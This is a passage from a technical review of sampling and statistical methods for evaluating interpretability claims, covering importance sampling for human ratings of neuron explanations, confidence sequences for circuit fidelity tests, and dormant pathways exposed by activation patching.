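and $c$ has disappeared. In a corpus of 100,000 tokens, a feature that fires 30 times scores 3,333 if all 30 firings are on the token. It also scores 3,333 if the token occurs only three times and the other 27 firings are on unrelated words. By Bayes' rule the ratio always equals precision divided by firing rate, so recall doesn't enter into it. The rarest features can get the highest scores, and a feature that fires only once, on a word that occurs only once, scores 100,000.

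In the study's first attempt, the top tokens of the twelve features that looked most selective occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text. The researchers therefore required at least 60 occurrences before scoring a token, which excludes rare concepts altogether. The study selected 600 features with high ratios from small Pythia models and tested whether removing a feature's contribution harmed the prediction of its token more than other predictions. However, 191 of the features could not be tested because their tokens were too rare in the part of the text reserved for this test. Of these, 118 shared the token "send" from the name "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and never in the reserved text. A minimum count does little to prevent this problem when all the occurrences come from one document.

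Four more features had no suitable control. Among the remaining 405, the removal test supported 45%. That figure would fall to 31% if the features too rare to test were counted as failures, and rise to 63% if all 195 excluded features were counted as successes. The 45% applies to all 600 features only if the test would have supported the same share of the untestable ones.

The same arithmetic applies whenever a study drops rare features before reporting how many are interpretable. If a share $s$ of the features remains and a proportion $R$ of those are interpretable, the true rate for the whole dictionary lies between $sR$ and $sR + (1-s)$. Kissane and colleagues judged about 80% of the features they sampled from GPT-2 Small to be interpretable, after removing those that were silent on 100,000 inputs. A feature that fires on one input in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being removed. Kissane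 and colleagues inspected 30 features per layer and gave confidence intervals. For a layer where they judged 80% interpretable, the interval runs from 61% to 92%. These intervals cover the error from inspecting only 30 of the remaining features but don't account for the removed ones.

The share of features dropped depends on the corpus and on how many examples the test requires. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled their contexts from only 320,000 tokens per corpus, in which a feature active on one token in 100,000 would fire about three times. Requiring ten firing examples reduced the number of Apertus-8B features they could evaluate by 51%. If a study reported 80% of the remaining features as interpretable, the rate for all the features could be anywhere from 39% to 90%. The reporting checklist they propose includes the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explaining model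 and a measure of stability, but not the number of features dropped, which readers would need to calculate that range.

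## Choosing which inputs human raters see

People can also judge explanations, but they cost far more per input than a language model, so the choice of inputs matters more. In most crowdsourced studies, raters see only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether the explanation fits them. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which studies neurons in image-recognition networks, used importance sampling to choose images for paid raters, with weights to correct for the choice. This is the most direct use of importance sampling to check explanations. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

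### Why they measure correlation

Raters who see only the strongest activations measure recall, so they can't tell when an explanation is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead score an explanation by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept, over every image in a dataset. Let $a_i$ be the activation on image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation gives $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the correlation over $N$ images is

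$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N u_i v_i.$$

When the feature is binary and both it and the concept are rare, this is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$, so an explanation needs both high precision and high recall to get a high score.

Correlation also did best when Oikarinen and colleagues compared metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons for particular image classes. Its average score for ranking correct explanations above wrong ones was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The average fell to 0.66 when they computed correlation the way many language-model studies do, on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, with no weights. In their doubling test for explanations that are too broad, ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons but the unweighted version fell for only 60%, because oversampling strong activations makes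 correlation behave more like recall.

So correlation needs either weights or a random sample, and a random sample is usually useless. The dataset here, ImageNet's validation set, has 50,000 images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. A random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none from a given class. Every label is then 0, so the labels have zero standard deviation and the correlation is undefined. Labelling all 50,000 images would avoid this, but it would cost about $600 per explanation, or more than a million dollars for a few thousand neurons.

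### The proposal

The ideal proposal for an average draws each item in proportion to the size of its contribution, which here is $|u_i v_i|$. The activations $u_i$ are known once the network has run on every image. The labels $v_i$ are what the raters are paid to supply, so Oikarinen and colleagues replace them with guesses from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Their method, *model-guided importance sampling*, works as follows:

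1. Run the network on all the images and standardise the activations to get $u_i$.
2. Have SigLIP estimate how likely each image is to contain the concept, and standardise the estimates to get $\hat v_i$.
3. Give each image a probability proportional to $|u_i \hat v_i|$.
4. Mix this with the uniform distribution, so that every image can be drawn:

$$q_i = 0.8\,\frac{|u_i\hat v_i|}{\sum_j |u_j\hat v_j|} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{N}.$$

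The second term makes this a defensive mixture, so no importance weight exceeds 5. Most draws are images that activate the neuron strongly and also seem to contain the concept. The guesses take little compute because SigLIP encodes the images only once, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and can then compare them with any number of explanations.

### Correcting the mean, the spread and the correlation

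Image $i$ has the weight $w_i = 1/(Nq_i)$. The raters' labels for the $n$ sampled images first give the concept's frequency, then the spread of the labels, and then the correlation:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac1n\sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad \hat\sigma_c^2 = \frac1n\sum_i w_i (c_i-\hat\mu_c)^2, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac1n\sum_i w_i u_i\,\frac{c_i-\hat\mu_c}{\hat\sigma_c}.$$

The mean and spread of the activations don't need to be estimated, because the network has run on every input. The concept's mean and spread are estimated from the same sample, and $\hat\sigma_c$ is in the denominator, so the result has a small bias, as any self-normalised estimate does. The project's web page describes the result as unbiased, which would be exactly true if the concept's mean and spread were also known in advance.

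A bigger difficulty is that the proposal is designed for the numerator. Suppose a feature fires with equal strength on 50 of the 50,000 images, the explanation's concept appears in those 50 and in 50 others where the feature is silent, and SigLIP recognises the concept perfectly. Recall is 1, precision is one half, and the true correlation is 0.71. A silent image's activation is almost exactly average, so a silent image with the concept has an $|u_i v_i|$ about a thousand times smaller than that of a firing image. A sample of 180 has an 84% chance of including none of the 50 silent images with the concept. The concept then appears to be half as common as it is, and the estimated correlation is about 1.00. If one of those silent images is sampled, it has a weight of about 1, compared with about 0.001 for each firing image, and the estimate falls to about 0.39.

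If the proposal accounted for the denominator, about a quarter of its draws would be those silent images. A simpler remedy is to draw some images by SigLIP's guess alone, regardless of the neuron's activation. Even if only a tenth of the draws were made this way, they would include about nine silent images in this example.

The neurons in the published study are probably less vulnerable to this problem, because many of them are active to some degree on most images. For those neurons, an image with unusually low activation has a sizeable $u_i$ and a fair chance of selection. The problem would be nearly as severe as possible for sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on almost all inputs.

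### How much sampling saves

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method in two ways. In the first, ImageNet's own labels replaced the raters, so the true correlation was known and they could draw any number of samples. Guided sampling needed about one-thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. They also grouped the 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP detected the matching concept, measured by AUROC, and compared the average relative error of the correlation estimated from 180 images. The last column below converts these errors into a rough reduction in sample size, assuming that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

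| SigLIP's AUROC on the concept | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided sampling | Rough saving in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% | none |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% | 1.4-fold |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% | 2-fold |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% | 6-fold |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% | 58-fold |

Most of the benefit comes from the half of the neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognises almost perfectly. This fits the leaky-proxy calculation, in which missing a tenth of the events removed nearly all the gain. For neurons where the guide was useless, it did no harm on average. But uniform sampling also had its lowest error on those neurons, probably because their concepts are more common in the data, so the result may not hold for concepts that are both rare and hard to recognise.

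A researcher without a guiding model can sample by activation alone. Oikarinen and colleagues tried probabilities proportional to powers of $|u_i|$, again with a uniform share of 0.2. The square worked best, and was much better than uniform sampling but worse than the guided version.

The other choices mattered less. A suitable uniform share reduced the error by around 10% compared with none, and 0.2 was best at about the planned sample size. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP, an older model of the same kind, raised the error by about 5%, while replacing it with SigLIP 2, a larger and newer model, lowered the error by about 2%.

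The second test used real raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They labelled 600 images for each of 10 neurons, with nine raters per image. The ImageNet labels again served as the correct answers, and the classes were chosen because they seemed fairly unambiguous. The raters made many mistakes, which is a separate problem from choosing which images they see.

### Mistaken labels

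Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that a rater on Mechanical Turk gives the wrong answer about 23% of the time. That would be tolerable for a common concept, but for one that appears in one of every 1,000 images, a single rating per image gives about 300 false positives for every true positive. A majority vote among three raters reduces the error rate to 13%, which still leaves over 150 false positives for every true positive.

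Rater mistakes greatly reduce the measured correlation. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the images that contain such a concept, so its true correlation with the explanation is 1. If mistakes are spread evenly over all images and people label the whole dataset, the measured correlation is 0.04 with one rater per image, 0.07 with a majority vote of three and 0.16 with a majority vote of nine. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the false positives grow in proportion.

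Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, but makes it harder to see. In a guided sample of 180 images for the same feature, about 144 contain the concept and about 36 are more or less random. A 23% error rate seems manageable in such a balanced sample, but the 144 images have weights of about 0.00125 and the 36 have weights of about 5. One mistaken "yes" among the random images adds 0.028 to the estimated frequency of the concept, while all 144 true positives together add 0.001. That mistake lowers the estimated correlation from 1 to about 0.18, and a majority vote of three raters would make about five such mistakes.

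Real raters probably make fewer mistakes than this on the random images, since few people would see a goat in a picture of a fire engine. The Mechanical Turk test supports this. Its results imply an error of about 25% in the correlation with 180 images and three raters, but the error would be well over 80% if the concept appeared in one in 1,000 images and mistakes were spread evenly. Either the mistakes cluster on ambiguous images or the concepts in the test were more common among the images shown. In both cases, the 23% applies to the images that raters saw and may be wrong for the random images, where the error rate matters most.

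### Combining the ratings

A majority vote treats two votes out of three as a certain "yes". *Bayesian rating aggregation*, the paper's second method, replaces the vote with the probability that the concept is present given the ratings. With an error rate $\eta$, a prior probability $\pi_i$ that image $i$ contains the concept, and $k$ "yes" votes out of $m$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{votes})} = \frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{2k-m}.$$

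With $\eta$ at 23%, each "yes" multiplies the odds by about 3.3 and each "no" divides them by the same amount. If the prior is 5%, the value Oikarinen and colleagues use when they give every image the same prior, three "yes" votes make the concept 66% likely, while two "yes" votes and one "no" make it 15% likely. These probabilities replace the zeros and ones in the correlation.

The exact value of a shared prior makes little difference. At a prior of 0.1%, three "yes" votes give a probability of only 4%, but the other probabilities shrink by similar factors, and correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. In the example with evenly spread mistakes, a perfect explanation measured over the whole dataset would score about 0.12 with the first prior and 0.13 with the second. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise found that any shared prior from 2% to 20% worked well.

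Using a different prior for each image, again from SigLIP, helps much more. If SigLIP assigns a very low probability to a goat in the picture of a fire engine, a stray "yes" has almost no effect. This matters for the random images with large weights, which would magnify such an error. Oikarinen and colleagues credit the aggregation with a further threefold reduction in the number of ratings needed, for a total of about 40-fold. Importance sampling and aggregation work best together. In a simulation with 23% noise, aggregation with uniform sampling needed 25 times as many ratings as the combination, and majority voting with uniform sampling needed 40 times as many.

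These factors depend on the design of the tests. Early estimates of the total saving were about 150-fold, and Oikarinen and colleagues reported about 60-fold on a workshop poster in July 2025. The costs are easier to establish. A task of 15 images takes about 15 seconds and costs 6 cents including fees, or 0.4 cents per rating. Evaluating an explanation with 180 images and three raters per image therefore costs $2.16. The full study evaluated 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs for $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 for uniform sampling and majority voting at the same accuracy.

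Because SigLIP supplies the prior, the scores partly reflect its predictions. If SigLIP wrongly gives an image a 0.1% chance of containing the concept, it takes six unanimous "yes" votes to make the concept more likely than not, and the study had three raters. SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than the combined method. Oikarinen and colleagues calculate that matching SigLIP alone with purely human ratings would take about 800 ratings per explanation. The study collected 540, so without the prior, the human ratings would probably have been less accurate than SigLIP alone.

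The prior also affects which explanation methods appear better. The study compared five methods on 100 neurons each from ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. The table shows the average correlation.

| Method | ResNet-50, shared prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, shared prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
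| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranks first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it is the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. DnD and MAIA, which use large language models, focus on the strongest activations and tend to give descriptions that are too specific. This explanation is plausible and agrees with what Paulo and colleagues found for explanations of language-model features.

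The study's version of Linear Explanations picks its concepts with SigLIP, so a SigLIP prior could favour it. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant with the SigLIP prior ($p$ of 0.002 and 0.004 for the two networks) but not with the shared prior (0.06 and 0.43). The test was unpaired, although both methods described the same neurons, and a paired test might have found a significant difference with the shared prior too. Using SigLIP 2 for the prior gave similar results, but this is a weak check because the two models are from the same family.

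The ranking is still more trustworthy than the scores. All the scores are low, which could mean poor explanations, neurons with several meanings, or mistaken labels. The raters also agreed less in the full study than in the test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.40 in the test, compared with 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer in the full study. Three authors who rated images from the test reached 0.77. Some of the disagreement in the full study came from vague explanations, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could apply consistently.

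### Second meanings and unfamiliar examples

One ResNet-50 neuron in the study by Oikarinen and colleagues fires on both trains and invertebrates. If the explanation is "trains", SigLIP detects no trains in the pictures of invertebrates, so the proposal hardly ever selects them. The score still falls as it should, because the mean and spread of $a$ already include the neuron's activations on those pictures, and raters would only have confirmed that they contain no trains. The lower score therefore reflects the incomplete explanation, but the sample seldom includes the pictures that would reveal the neuron's second meaning. Finding that meaning takes a random sample of the neuron's firings, which can be drawn without SigLIP.

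The guide does more harm when it fails to detect the concept in the explanation. Suppose a feature fires on 50 images, all of which contain the concept, but SigLIP detects it in only 25, perhaps because the others are drawings. The true correlation is 1. In 91% of samples of 180 images, none of those other 25 appears and the estimated correlation is about 0.71, so a correct explanation looks incomplete. Sampling by activation alone would avoid this error, since it treats all 50 images alike, but it would still miss images that contain the concept without activating the feature.

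The two kinds of mistake push the score in opposite directions, so a low or high score doesn't show which has happened. A safer proposal would combine four parts: SigLIP's guess times the activation, the activation alone, the guess alone, and the uniform distribution. The weights would use the combined probability, and the estimate would remain approximately unbiased. Only the uniform part would cover images that contain the concept but that SigLIP misses and that don't activate the feature. If a trigger appears in none of the 50,000 images, the feature's dormant response to it would not affect the score.

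### Language-model features

No published work seems to use model-guided importance sampling on features in language models. Recent work still chooses test examples by activation, without weighting the results to correct for that choice. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), GPT-5 predicted the activations of a feature that the paper links to hallucination. It was tested on 24 texts, eight from among the feature's strongest activations and 16 spread over its range, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual activations. Even a random sample of 24 texts would leave a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.85, and this sample was far from random, so 0.67 can't be taken as the correlation over ordinary text.

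Human studies that use hard negatives also don't show how common the near misses are. For *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each judged 50 features. They read an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, then chose the text that made the feature fire. With the best method's explanations, they were right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a demanding test of whether an explanation separates a feature from its near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a similar test for language-model judges, with the same limitation. It uses up to 50 texts per feature on which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction fires.

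Adapting the method to text looks feasible. An embedding model could replace SigLIP, since it also encodes each passage once and compares it with any explanation. Raters would be slower, because reading a passage takes longer than the second or so needed to look at a picture. Rarity is the harder problem. If a feature fires on one passage in 100,000 and raters see 180 passages drawn from the same proposal, one mistaken "yes" on a random passage would add about 2,800 times as much to the concept's estimated frequency as all the true positives combined. Some of the money saved by showing raters fewer passages would have to pay for checking every "yes" on a heavily weighted passage, preferably with a second group of more careful raters.

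Oikarinen and colleagues also expect explanation methods to rank differently on sparse autoencoder features. These features more often have a single meaning that is clear from their strongest activations, which would favour methods like DnD and MAIA.

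## Directing tests of circuits towards likely failures

Besides explaining what makes features fire, researchers make claims about what features and other components do. They test these claims by changing activations while the network runs. A claim can hold for almost every change but fail for a few, and plain sampling can miss these failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses importance sampling to direct the tests towards changes that are likely to expose a failure.

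### Circuits and interventions

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular task. A standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers have attributed this to a circuit of attention heads, components that move information between tokens.

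An *intervention* changes some of a network's activations and then runs the rest of the computation as usual. Ablation removes an activation or replaces it with an average. Patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If copying a component's activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling locations. To test a whole circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it with ones from another input and check whether the output stays the same.

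Observing activations is a poor substitute for intervening. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an importance score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after their main analysis, but they also prove that activations on natural inputs don't generally determine the effect of an intervention, which can push the network in directions that never occur on those inputs. Rarely firing features are also difficult to test because removing one changes nothing on most inputs, and the few inputs on which it has an effect may be ones to which the output is unusually sensitive.

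### Worst cases in a plain sample

Most circuit evaluations report an average over inputs, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024) looked for the worst cases. For each of three published circuits, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's output distribution and the circuit's.

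For the indirect object circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. In several of the worst pairs, one person gives another a kiss, and the full model predicts the recipient's name while the circuit predicts "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only when a romantic object appears. This doesn't explain the other four, which involve a basketball. The dataset has only eight objects, so a kiss is a common input. Rarer objects could produce failures that don't appear in any of the million pairs.

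Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples it takes to bound a high percentile of the divergence. With 59 independent samples, the largest value is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. A bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a small margin, takes 31,236 samples. Neither bound limits how large the divergence can be above its percentile. Because the million pairs reuse the same 1,000 inputs, the researchers conservatively count them as 1,000 independent samples in these calculations.

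### The target and the proposal

Asiaee starts by stating exactly what a test measures. Let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of inputs and $\Pi$ the distribution of interventions that the claim is about. Each test draws an input $X$ and an intervention $I$ and produces a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The target quantity is the average score

$$\theta = \mathbb E_{X\sim\mathcal D,\; I\sim\Pi}\,[Y(X,I)].$$

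For a simplified version of a network, $Y$ can be 1 when the original and the simplified version disagree after matching interventions, and 0 when they agree. The *fidelity* is then $1-\theta$. For patching, $Y$ can be the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores, called *recovery*. If $g$ measures the model's preference for the correct name, the recovery is

$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

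with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

The interventions come from a mixture of the target distribution and an adaptive proposal $\tilde q_t$:

$$q_t = (1-a)\,\Pi + a\,\tilde q_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)} \le \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

This is the defensive mixture from the first section, with $1-a$ as the target's share. If $a=0.5$, no weight can exceed 2. The subscript $t$ means the proposal can change after every test. It might give more probability to interventions similar to earlier failures, or to ones with large effects as estimated from gradients.

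Changing the proposal in response to results might seem to bias the estimate, but the weights prevent this as long as the researcher fixes each proposal before seeing the next score. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected value of the next weighted score is

$$\sum_i q_t(i)\,\frac{\Pi(i)}{q_t(i)}\,\mathbb E_X[Y(X,i)] = \theta.$$

This holds whatever happened in earlier tests, so the average of the weighted scores is unbiased if their number is fixed in advance. If the researcher instead stops when the results look good, the average can be biased.

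### Intervals that allow repeated checking

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop sampling once the results seem convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. Checking at many sample sizes raises the chance that at least one interval misses. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Researchers can therefore check at any time and stop for any reason without losing that guarantee.

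The simplest construction divides the permitted 5% among all possible sample sizes, giving less to each later one. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, the interval extends

$$\frac{1}{1-a}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the estimate. This is safe but wide, because it takes no account of how little the scores may vary.

A second construction uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value $m$ of the mean, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that $m$ is wrong. After each score $B_t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gambler's money is multiplied by $1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)$, where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet. If $m$ is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The interval contains every $m$ for which the gambler hasn't reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, the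 interval excludes wrong values quickly.

Asiaee tested both constructions in 500 runs, checking the interval after every ten samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. At the 95% level, the betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of runs, and the simple intervals contained it in all of them.

### Results on MNIST and GPT-2 Small

The main experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Asiaee used several methods to simplify its second hidden layer, which has 512 units. Each test replaced the values of some of the remaining units with their values for another image, in both the original and the simplified network, and compared the two networks' predictions.

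When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, no simplified network reached a fidelity of 0.90. The best one in the main comparison, which kept the 256 units whose activations varied most, had a fidelity of 0.69. When the chance was 10%, the same network had a fidelity of 0.99. A claim about fidelity therefore means little unless it specifies the intervention distribution. Showing that the fidelity was at least 0.90 took 64 tests with betting intervals and 1,141 with the simple intervals.

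On GPT-2 Small, Asiaee measured recovery for indirect object circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads, using only plain sampling. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972, and betting intervals took 102 to 118 tests to show that it was at least 0.90. For the 13-head circuit, the lower bound after 2,000 tests was 0.966. That is strong evidence about the average, but the patch could still restore nothing in 3.4% of cases.

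Asiaee tested adaptive sampling only on the MNIST network. With $a=0.3$, the tests compared plain sampling with a fixed proposal that favoured units with large outgoing weights and a learning proposal that favoured units swapped in earlier failures. The table gives the median number of tests over five runs, all with betting intervals.

| Task | Plain sampling | Fixed proposal | Learning proposal |
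|---|---|---|---|
| Show that fidelity is below 0.70 (true value about 0.55) | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Show that fidelity is at least 0.90 (true value about 0.92) | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

The learning proposal did about as well as plain sampling at rejecting the bad claim, doing better in three of the five matched runs, but it needed about three times as many tests to confirm the good one. The difference in confirming the good claim is uncertain, because the middle half of runs took from 763 to 3,263 tests with plain sampling and from 806 to 4,031 with the learning proposal. But in a separate comparison using the fixed proposal, raising $a$ from 0 to 0.7 also increased the median number of tests needed to confirm a different claim, from 64 to 255.

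Neither task is a good test of rare-event sampling. When fidelity is 0.55, 45% of interventions expose a failure, and even a proposal that always chose a failure would only halve the variance at $a=0.3$. The learning proposal updated only after every 100 tests, so it had usually changed at most once before the bad claim was rejected. When fidelity is 0.92, a proposal that always chose a failure would cut the variance about sixfold, so the poor result there suggests that the proposals didn't predict failures well.

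### Finding failures and ruling them out

Asiaee gives no formal explanation for the difference between rejecting and confirming a claim, but a calculation with rarer failures shows why there should be a difference. Suppose that one intervention in 10,000 exposes a failure, $a$ is 0.5, and the adaptive proposal chooses a failure half the time, keeping the natural proportions among failures. About a quarter of draws are then failures, each with a weight of about 0.0004, while successes each have a weight of about 1.33.

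| What the researcher averages | Variance per test | Tests needed to measure the failure rate to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, plain sampling | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| Weighted failures | 0.00000003 | 300 |
| Weighted successes | 0.33 | 3.3 billion |

Averaging weighted failures reduces the variance about 3,300-fold, while averaging weighted successes raises it by the same factor. The weighted success score is 0 in a quarter of tests and 1.33 in the rest, so it varies widely even though the claim almost always holds. Asiaee's fidelity score avoids this problem because it counts disagreements. A recovery score counts successes, so a researcher using adaptive sampling should instead average the shortfall, which is 1 minus the recovery.

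That change improves the estimate but doesn't make absence easier to prove. Suppose that $n$ tests expose no failure. Each test draws from the target with probability $1-a$, so if the failure rate is $p$, each test has at least a $(1-a)p$ chance of exposing one. At 95% confidence, the limit of about $3/n$ for plain sampling therefore becomes

$$\frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

At $a=0.5$, adaptive testing needs twice as many tests as plain testing to reach the same conclusion. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 plain tests or 60,000 adaptive tests, all without a failure.

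In the example, 11 adaptive tests have a 95% chance of exposing a failure, while plain sampling needs about 30,000 tests for the same chance. But finding no failure in 11 adaptive tests would be only weak evidence that none exist, because the proposal might never choose the kind of input that fails. It would be strong evidence if the researcher knew that the proposal would choose a failure half the time whenever failures existed, but the tests themselves can't establish that.

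Asiaee's betting intervals need about twice as many tests as this limit requires, because the method allows no bet larger than one half. On an unsimplified copy of the MNIST network, where no failure is possible, they needed 64 plain tests to show a fidelity of at least 0.90 and 125 to show 0.95. If the number of tests had been fixed in advance, 29 and 59 would have been enough. The simple intervals needed 889 and 4,172. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the simple intervals would need about 2.4 billion tests without a failure, and the betting intervals about 60,000.

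The limit on bets also wastes the advantage of finding rare failures. In the example, the failures have such small weights that each one adds at most 0.01% to the gambler's money, so it would take about 120,000 adaptive tests to show that the failure rate is above zero, compared with about 80,000 plain ones. The theory allows much larger bets for this purpose. With well-chosen bets, about 50 adaptive tests could show that the rate is at least half its true value, which would take about 155,000 plain tests. The 3,300-fold reduction in variance therefore helps to establish a lower limit on the failure rate only with a different betting rule, and it barely helps with the upper limit.

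These wide intervals do protect against under-coverage. If the proposal finds only half of the failures, nearly every run of 1,000 tests will give an estimate of about half the true rate. An ordinary standard error would make that estimate look precise, as it did with the leaky proxy. Asiaee's betting interval would include the true rate, though it would run from zero to about 1.2%, which is 120 times that rate.

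A proposal fitted to past failures also has no data to fit until the first failure is found. If failures are rare, finding the first one takes about as long as with plain sampling, unless gradients or near misses can guide the search.

Sampling usually cannot prove that failures are absent. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses formal verification to certify that a circuit remains faithful, within a stated tolerance, for every replacement activation in a continuous range. The guarantee applies only to the range and reference inputs that the researcher chooses.

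### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also create a failure or a success that the network would never produce by itself. Patching can combine activations in ways that no natural input does, and normally inactive parts of the network may respond to the combination. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden values are $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and its output is $2h_2+h_3$. The value of $h_1$ has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ would have an effect but is always zero.

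Suppose a researcher patches the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output changes from 1 to 5. In an ordinary run the whole signal passes through $h_3$, but the patch makes it seem that the patched direction carries the input. Makelov and colleagues call a direction *dormant* if patching in values from ordinary inputs almost never changes the output much, but patching in some other value would change it a lot.

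They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Patching one direction in a middle layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer strengthened the preference by 8%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue against calling such results illusions. The patch changed the model's prediction only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. They also show that the check used to expose the effect can reject a correct answer. In the tiny network, patching $h_3$ correctly changes the output from 1 to 5, but removing the supposedly irrelevant part of that direction reduces the output to 1.8. A large drop in this check therefore justifies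 further investigation but doesn't prove that there is a dormant pathway.

Later work examined the activations that interventions create rather than single examples. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common intervention methods produce activations unlike those from natural inputs. Some differences are harmless because they don't affect later layers, while others may activate hidden pathways.

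Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions used them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", a method that searches for effective interventions readily found the planted pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mostly on the planted pathways. On this task, those successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, so distance from natural activations didn't reveal the problem.

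Limiting later neurons to their normal ranges and measuring how much of the decision disappeared worked much better. But this method often failed for a fourth kind of pathway, in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination of their values is unusual.

These results affect how much one can conclude from finding no failures in an unmodified model. In one set of tests on Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen's method flagged none of 2,232 successful interventions. If those were independent, the upper limit on the share of successes the method would flag is about 0.13%. The method caught around 90% of planted pathways of the three more visible kinds, so the upper limit on the share of successes that rely on those kinds is about 0.15%. It caught only 1 of 1,182 successes that relied on the fourth kind, so the result sets no limit on the share that rely on that kind. In Qwen2.5-7B,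 the method flagged 49 of 154 successes in a restricted search on a grammar task, but without planted pathways nobody can confirm that those interventions used the wrong mechanism.

If $\Pi$ includes interventions that activate dormant pathways, those interventions count towards $\theta$. An adaptive search for failures may then concentrate on them and expose weaknesses that never matter in ordinary use. Importance weights don't solve this problem, because they correct for the choice of proposal, not for an unsuitable target. Patching can also show that a dormant pathway exists without identifying an input that would activate it.

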